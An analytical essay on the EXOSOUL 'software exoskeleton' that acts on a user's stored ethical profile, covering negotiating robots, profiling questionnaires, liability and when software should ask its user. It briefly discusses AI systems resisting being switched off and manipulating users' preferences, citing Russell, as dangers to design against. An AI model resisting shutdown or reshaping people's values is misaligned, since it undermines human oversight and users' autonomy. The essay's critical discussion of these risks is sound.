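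The sick passenger has to give up some privacy to get help, as Inverardi acknowledges when she describes a "tradeoff privacy disposition". This is uncomfortable because Inverardi counts control over personal information as part of dignity, and only the person who needs help has to give some of it up. B's passenger also discloses her illness before she knows whether A's passenger is generous, so she may still get no help.

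Memon and colleagues limit how much the robots reveal about their users. The robots never exchange ethical profiles. They disclose one condition at a time, and users may withhold any condition. But each refusal prompts a further disclosure, so by the time a negotiation fails, both robots have disclosed every condition they were allowed to share. The researchers suggest secure multiparty computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result without either side seeing the other's data. This could determine who should park while revealing little else to either car.

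In the *RobEthiChor* procedure, negotiation ends as soon as one robot accepts, which prevents two generous users from deferring to each other forever. If each user ranks the other's need above her own, whoever claims the lift first would presumably get it, which is arbitrary but harmless. This did not happen in the tests, where the starting order never changed the result. If the two users have identical grades and conditions, neither claim outweighs the other and neither robot gives way.

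When neither user will yield, the robots fall back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. In simulations with 45 pairs of invented users, this happened in 40 of 180 runs (22.2 per cent) in the airport setting and 48 of 180 (26.7 per cent) in the hospital setting. Memon and colleagues class the fallback as hard ethics. In her chapter, Inverardi treats order of arrival as only a default, and she is right, because no law generally requires it. The distinction matters because users may override a default but not the law.

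A third car, C, with a healthy passenger complicates this, because if A simply drives on, the space goes to the closest remaining car, which may be C. *RobEthiChor* covers only two parties, a limit that *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (2026) also notes in earlier work on ethical negotiation. In *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) still list negotiation among many parties as an open challenge. In this case, though, A could simply transfer its claim to B and take B's place in the order. C would be no worse off than if A had parked there, so nobody would need to ask C's passenger.

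## Software that acts on a user's values, and the rule that humans decide

Passengers who want their cars to act generously need a way to communicate this to the cars. Inverardi proposes a program that belongs to the user, holds a description of her moral and privacy preferences (her ethical profile) and deals with autonomous systems for her. The general aim is digital empowerment, which means giving users the technical means to express their preferences to a system and, where appropriate, override its decisions. But the Vienna Manifesto calls for automated systems to support human decisions without replacing them, and a program that applies a passenger's profile while she isn't paying attention is itself an automated system.

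### The software exoskeleton

Inverardi and four colleagues proposed the idea in *A Software Exoskeleton to Protect and Support Citizen's Ethics and Privacy* (Autili, Di Ruscio and colleagues, 2019). An exoskeleton is a supporting frame outside the body, like a beetle's shell. The software version surrounds a person's interactions with the digital world.

The project's website, Exosoul, explains the design through an imaginary citizen called Aurora. Her exoskeleton blocks or adapts any interaction that would be morally unacceptable to her. It might be a software library on her own devices, or an interface that she "wears", perhaps eventually on a chip in her body. The researchers plan one mechanism for her data and another for the machines she uses:

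- **Active data.** Once Aurora shares a photograph, she loses track of it. The researchers would wrap each piece of data in code that governs its use and sharing according to her preferences. The code could also destroy the data, depending on how other people use it.
- **An ethical actuator.** This component sits between the part of a machine that chooses an action and the part that carries it out. In a car, it would intercept commands on their way from the driving software to the steering and brakes, and stop any that Aurora's preferences rule out.

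Both mechanisms need the producers' cooperation, since no outsider can insert a component between a car's software and its brakes. The project therefore intends to publish requirements for producers. Aurora will deal only with "the part of the digital world that accepts" them, which could leave her with very few services.

The Digital Humanism Initiative scheduled Inverardi's talk, "making humans digital to remain human", for the Vienna workshop in March 2022, just before Edward Lee's talk on the fundamental differences between humans and digital machines. Slides she had shown in Pisa less than four months earlier suggest what she meant by this seemingly contradictory title. In them, she wants people to stop being passive components of other people's systems and to interact with machines on equal terms "by becoming autonomous systems" themselves. Presumably, a person becomes digital by acquiring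 a digital representative, and remains human because the representative acts on that person's values.

According to the Pisa slides, the team still had to work out how to express a user's preferences, how to generate an exoskeleton automatically, and how to get from a general preference to an actual decision.

### What a profile contains

*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* defines an ethical profile as a pair (*D*, *R*). *D* is a set of ethical dispositions, such as giving way to people with health conditions or to anyone with a small child. *R* contains an ordering of those dispositions for each context, so a user may have different priorities in a hospital and in an airport. The orderings can be partial, so a user need not rank every disposition against every other. She can state her priorities when she registers, or the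 robot can start with default priorities and adapt them, or it can learn her priorities from her feedback.

The word "disposition" comes from philosophy. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024), which Inverardi co-wrote, uses it for a property that may show itself when something triggers it. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and a passenger can be generous even if she never meets anyone who needs her parking space. The concept suits software well because a programmer can write a disposition as a trigger and a response.

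Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues, in *Exosoul* (2022), sketch how the program would work on the web:

1. The user answers a questionnaire, and the program assigns her one of several default profiles.
2. When she opens a website or an app, a proxy (a program standing between her and the service) analyses it.
3. If an ethical question comes up, the proxy passes it to an inference engine, which works out an answer from her profile.
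4. The proxy fills in the form with that answer, or acts on it.
5. Her feedback gradually turns the default profile into a personal one.

A note on their diagram adds that the user "will always be in the loop, confirming the choices".

### Two attempts to profile people

Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues tested the first step on students at the University of L'Aquila. They recruited 330, dropped 13 with extreme scores and analysed the other 317, whose average age was 20.5. A questionnaire lasting about 15 minutes measured the students' moral outlook, four personality traits (honesty-humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism) and their respect for external norms. The students also reported how often they used other people's personal information without permission or infringed copyright, and how careful they were about their own privacy.

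The researchers then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups people with similar answers. They called one group of 210 students "virtuous" and another of 107 "opportunist". The virtuous students reported more caution and fewer privacy violations and copyright infringements.

All three differences were statistically significant, but they were too small to be much use for predicting what an individual will do. The published figures imply that a student's group accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in privacy violations, 9 per cent in copyright infringements and 2 per cent in caution. (Alfieri and colleagues also report that a statistical check put nearly 99 per cent of students in the right group. That check used the same answers that had defined the groups, so it says little about behaviour.)

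The result is even weaker for Inverardi's purposes. Using software without a licence is illegal, and using other people's personal information without permission often is too. Under her decision rule, an exoskeleton may not help a user break the law. Only one of the three, caution about one's own privacy, clearly belongs to the user's soft ethics, and the profiles predict it worst.

The study also treats predicting behaviour as a way to learn moral preferences. But a student who copies software may wish she didn't, and a program that accurately predicted her behaviour would then base its actions on behaviour she regrets.

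The next year, the project's philosophers replaced the first questionnaire. *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati and colleagues, 2023), which Inverardi did not co-write, criticizes it for its "poor predictive powers" and for labelling people by a moral standard that the researchers had chosen. The new questionnaire describes thirteen situations and asks what the respondent would do. In one, the ticket machine at a post office breaks down, a clerk starts writing out numbers by hand, and the respondent must say whether she would stop to help. She then rates from 1 to 5 how much four considerations influenced her: the consequences for others, the consequences for herself, her personal experience, and respect for the law.

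Of the 122 participants, 88 finished, taking 26 minutes on average. The researchers report that the situations brought out the considerations they were designed to test, but the figures are less clear. Fourteen people would not tell an acquaintance about a lie that was damaging her reputation. The researchers attribute this to fear of personal consequences, which scored 4.36, but personal experience scored higher, at 4.43. Personal experience scored highly nearly everywhere, which the researchers admit made it "not very informative", and they plan to split it in two.

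Asking for reasons is an improvement, because someone who gives way out of concern for others will probably act differently in a new situation than someone who gives way for fear of a fine. But the 2023 study didn't test whether the answers predict anything. Together, the two studies don't show that a program can work out from a questionnaire what a person would want in a situation the questionnaire didn't mention.

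### What exists so far

Parts of the exoskeleton exist, mostly as research prototypes. In *Engineering Digital Systems for Humanity*, De Sanctis, Inverardi and Pelliccione (2024) report that researchers have applied the approach to privacy profiles and to more general ethical profiles. They also want to generate a controller automatically from a description of a robot's task and the user's preferences. The controller would mediate between the robot and the user, and detect when to hand control back to a human. One of their examples is a care robot whose elderly user is distressed by the absence of people.

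In 2025 Inverardi published two more papers from this work. The negotiating robots come from *RobEthiChor*, whose simulations used invented users. She wrote the journal article "Ethics label for digital systems to promote transparency and user awareness", which Autili, Memon and colleagues cite, with four colleagues. A label is a more modest remedy than an exoskeleton because it informs a user and leaves her to act.

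*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a test on a real robot, ARI, a humanoid made by PAL Robotics. The robot guides a person through physical exercises, and one of its rules specifies when it must leave the decision to her by asking whether she wants to rest, stop or continue. The result is small because the test covered a single representative rule, but it showed that the robot could carry out the right instruction for the circumstances.

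The European Commission proposed a browser signal that would express a user's cookie preferences. It would be the clearest real case of software expressing a user's choice, in effect an exoskeleton with a very short profile. The member states' agreed position leaves the signal out, though the European Parliament could still restore it.

This matters more to EXOSOUL than any laboratory result. Recording whether someone agrees to tracking is technically far easier than recording how generous she is. If governments won't require producers to accept a user's tracking preference, they are unlikely to require carmakers to accept a record of her generosity.

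### Does the software support a decision or replace it?

The exoskeleton appears to replace the user's decision. When car A leaves the space to car B, nobody in car A has thought about B's passenger. Nida-Rümelin and Staudacher oppose letting AI make ethical decisions, and their idea of human authorship, which requires people to act for reasons, suggests why. The other passenger's illness is a reason to give way, but a high generosity score in a profile only records how someone once responded to reasons. Staudacher argues in an essay for bidt that digital technologies should be treated as instruments. In a joint interview for bidt, the two philosophers call machines "our tools", and tools do not deliberate and cannot be held responsible.

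The project's plans for liability make this worse. Exosoul suggests that producers could be "relieved from the liability burden" because responsibility would pass to users according to the ethics they specified. This would satisfy the letter of the Manifesto, which requires accountable decision makers. But if the program has inferred Aurora's ethics from a questionnaire, she would be responsible for a decision she neither made nor foresaw, while the company that designed the car would not. A proposal meant to correct an imbalance of power should not shift liability to the weaker party.

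There is also a good case that software acting on a stored profile follows the rule, because people often decide in advance. A tenant who sets up a standing order has decided to pay her rent, although a computer makes the payment each month. Without an exoskeleton, the passenger in car A would not be deliberating about the parking space either, because her car would apply its producer's default. Compared with that default, a stored profile brings the decision closer to a human being, and to the right one, the passenger herself. Alfieri, Donati and colleagues insist that "it is always the user who chooses" and that the machine adapts to her choices.

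The comparison with a standing order holds only for preferences the user has stated. Software that refuses all tracking cookies because she told it to is carrying out her decision. If it refuses them because her answers resemble those of cautious students, it has made the decision for her, and it may well be wrong, given how little the 2022 profiles explained. An inferred preference should count as a suggestion until she confirms it.

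Privacy is a human right, so a decision about cookies could affect human rights, and the Manifesto's rule requires a human to make it. If that meant a new decision each time, the rule would forbid the browser signal and require the endless banners that Inverardi complains about. It makes more sense to count a clear standing instruction as a human decision.

In other cases, the exoskeleton does nothing to satisfy the rule. De Sanctis and colleagues call people "passive" if they merely experience a system's decisions, such as applicants whose bank uses AI to decide on loans. An applicant's own software can't intercept a decision made on the bank's computers. Many of the decisions that most seriously affect people's rights are of this kind, and for these the Manifesto's demand for a human decision maker is still needed.

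### Overriding, and being asked

Inverardi's main safeguard is that users can override the system. This works well when they notice what the software is doing and can reverse it. They can change a cookie setting the next day, but they may have only a few seconds to stop their car from giving up a parking space. If the software discloses a user's illness to a stranger, active data might delete the message, but a stranger who has read it will still know. The software therefore has to ask before it does anything irreversible.

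Software that asked its user about everything would defeat its purpose. Stuart Russell's chapter in *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* (2022) offers a principled way to decide when to ask. Russell rejects the usual approach of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people can't specify their objectives completely and correctly. He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, but which start out uncertain about those preferences and learn about them from human behaviour. He and his colleagues have shown that such a machine never has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and in general it will defer to them.

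A simple calculation shows why. Suppose Aurora's software is about to act, and she would approve with probability *p*. She gains *G* from the action if she would approve of it and loses *L* if she wouldn't. Acting at once is therefore worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If the software asks first, she permits the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is *pG* − *c*, where *c* is the burden of interrupting her. Asking is better whenever (1 − *p*)*L* is greater than *c*. If interruptions are no burden, asking never does harm, and it helps unless the software is already certain of her wishes.

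The table applies this to three decisions, with invented numbers and the cost of an interruption set at 1.

| Decision | Chance that the software is wrong | Loss if it is wrong | Average loss from not asking | Better to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse tracking cookies | 5% | 4 | 0.2 | act |
| Give up a parking space | 10% | 30 | 3 | ask |
| Tell another car about an illness | 5% | 400 | 20 | ask |

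The software is equally reliable in the first and last rows, but only the last justifies an interruption. To apply such a rule, the exoskeleton would have to store a confidence level with each preference, which a label such as "virtuous" does not include.

The calculation assumes that Aurora answers carefully, but the cookie banners show that people stop answering carefully when they face too many questions. Moral questions may be more tiring still. People took about two minutes for each situation in the 2023 questionnaire, and more than a quarter didn't finish. Lee, the Manifesto's second listed author, argues in his chapter of *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* that AI systems are so good at influencing people that "putting a human in the loop does not necessarily help". The user's confirmation is worth something only if the software presents the question fairly, so whoever writes the exoskeleton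 has some of the power that Inverardi wants to take from producers.

### Values that change

Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues expect their profiles to stay fairly stable, because personality traits generally do. This is hard to reconcile with the Pisa slides, in which Inverardi describes everyday morality as "in constant flux" between norms, consequences and virtues. Personality may well stay the same while moral views change. Someone who nurses a sick parent for a year may come to think differently about who deserves a parking space, with no change in her conscientiousness. The 2023 paper's view, that the program must constantly update a profile, is better.

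Software that updates its model of a user's values may also change those values. Russell warns that AI systems must have no incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and he thinks the algorithms that select content on social media already manipulate users into clicking more predictably. An exoskeleton could do something similar by accident. If Aurora approves its suggestions out of habit, it will treat each approval as evidence about her values, become more confident and ask her less often. Its predictions would then become more accurate partly because it had influenced her preferences. As a partial remedy, the exoskeleton could ask about old preferences again from time to time and give less weight to approvals she makes in half a second.

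Viola Schiaffonati, who co-wrote the Manifesto, considers what such delegation does to the user in *Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies* (2024), which examines technologies designed to shape people's moral conduct. She imagines a faultless lock that stops drunk people from driving, and a smart showerhead that learns its owner's habits and halves her water use without making the shower less pleasant. Although the lock could save lives, most people would refuse it when asked, and nearly all would buy the showerhead, which, unlike the lock, does not visibly limit what they can do.

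The exoskeleton is meant to avoid the main complaint against such devices, because the user supplies the morality. But like the showerhead, it works in the background, and Schiaffonati's other worry applies to both. People who constantly delegate moral decisions may lose the ability to make them, or stop noticing that there was a decision to make. For example, a passenger whose car always acts generously on her behalf may stop looking to see who is waiting for the space.

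Inverardi could reply that her users must think about their values to set up a profile, which takes more thought than accepting a producer's default. That is true at setup, but whether users keep thinking about their values depends on how often the software asks for their reasons as well as their consent. The 2023 questionnaire, with its broken ticket machine and four ratings, is a better model for asking about reasons than a button marked "confirm".
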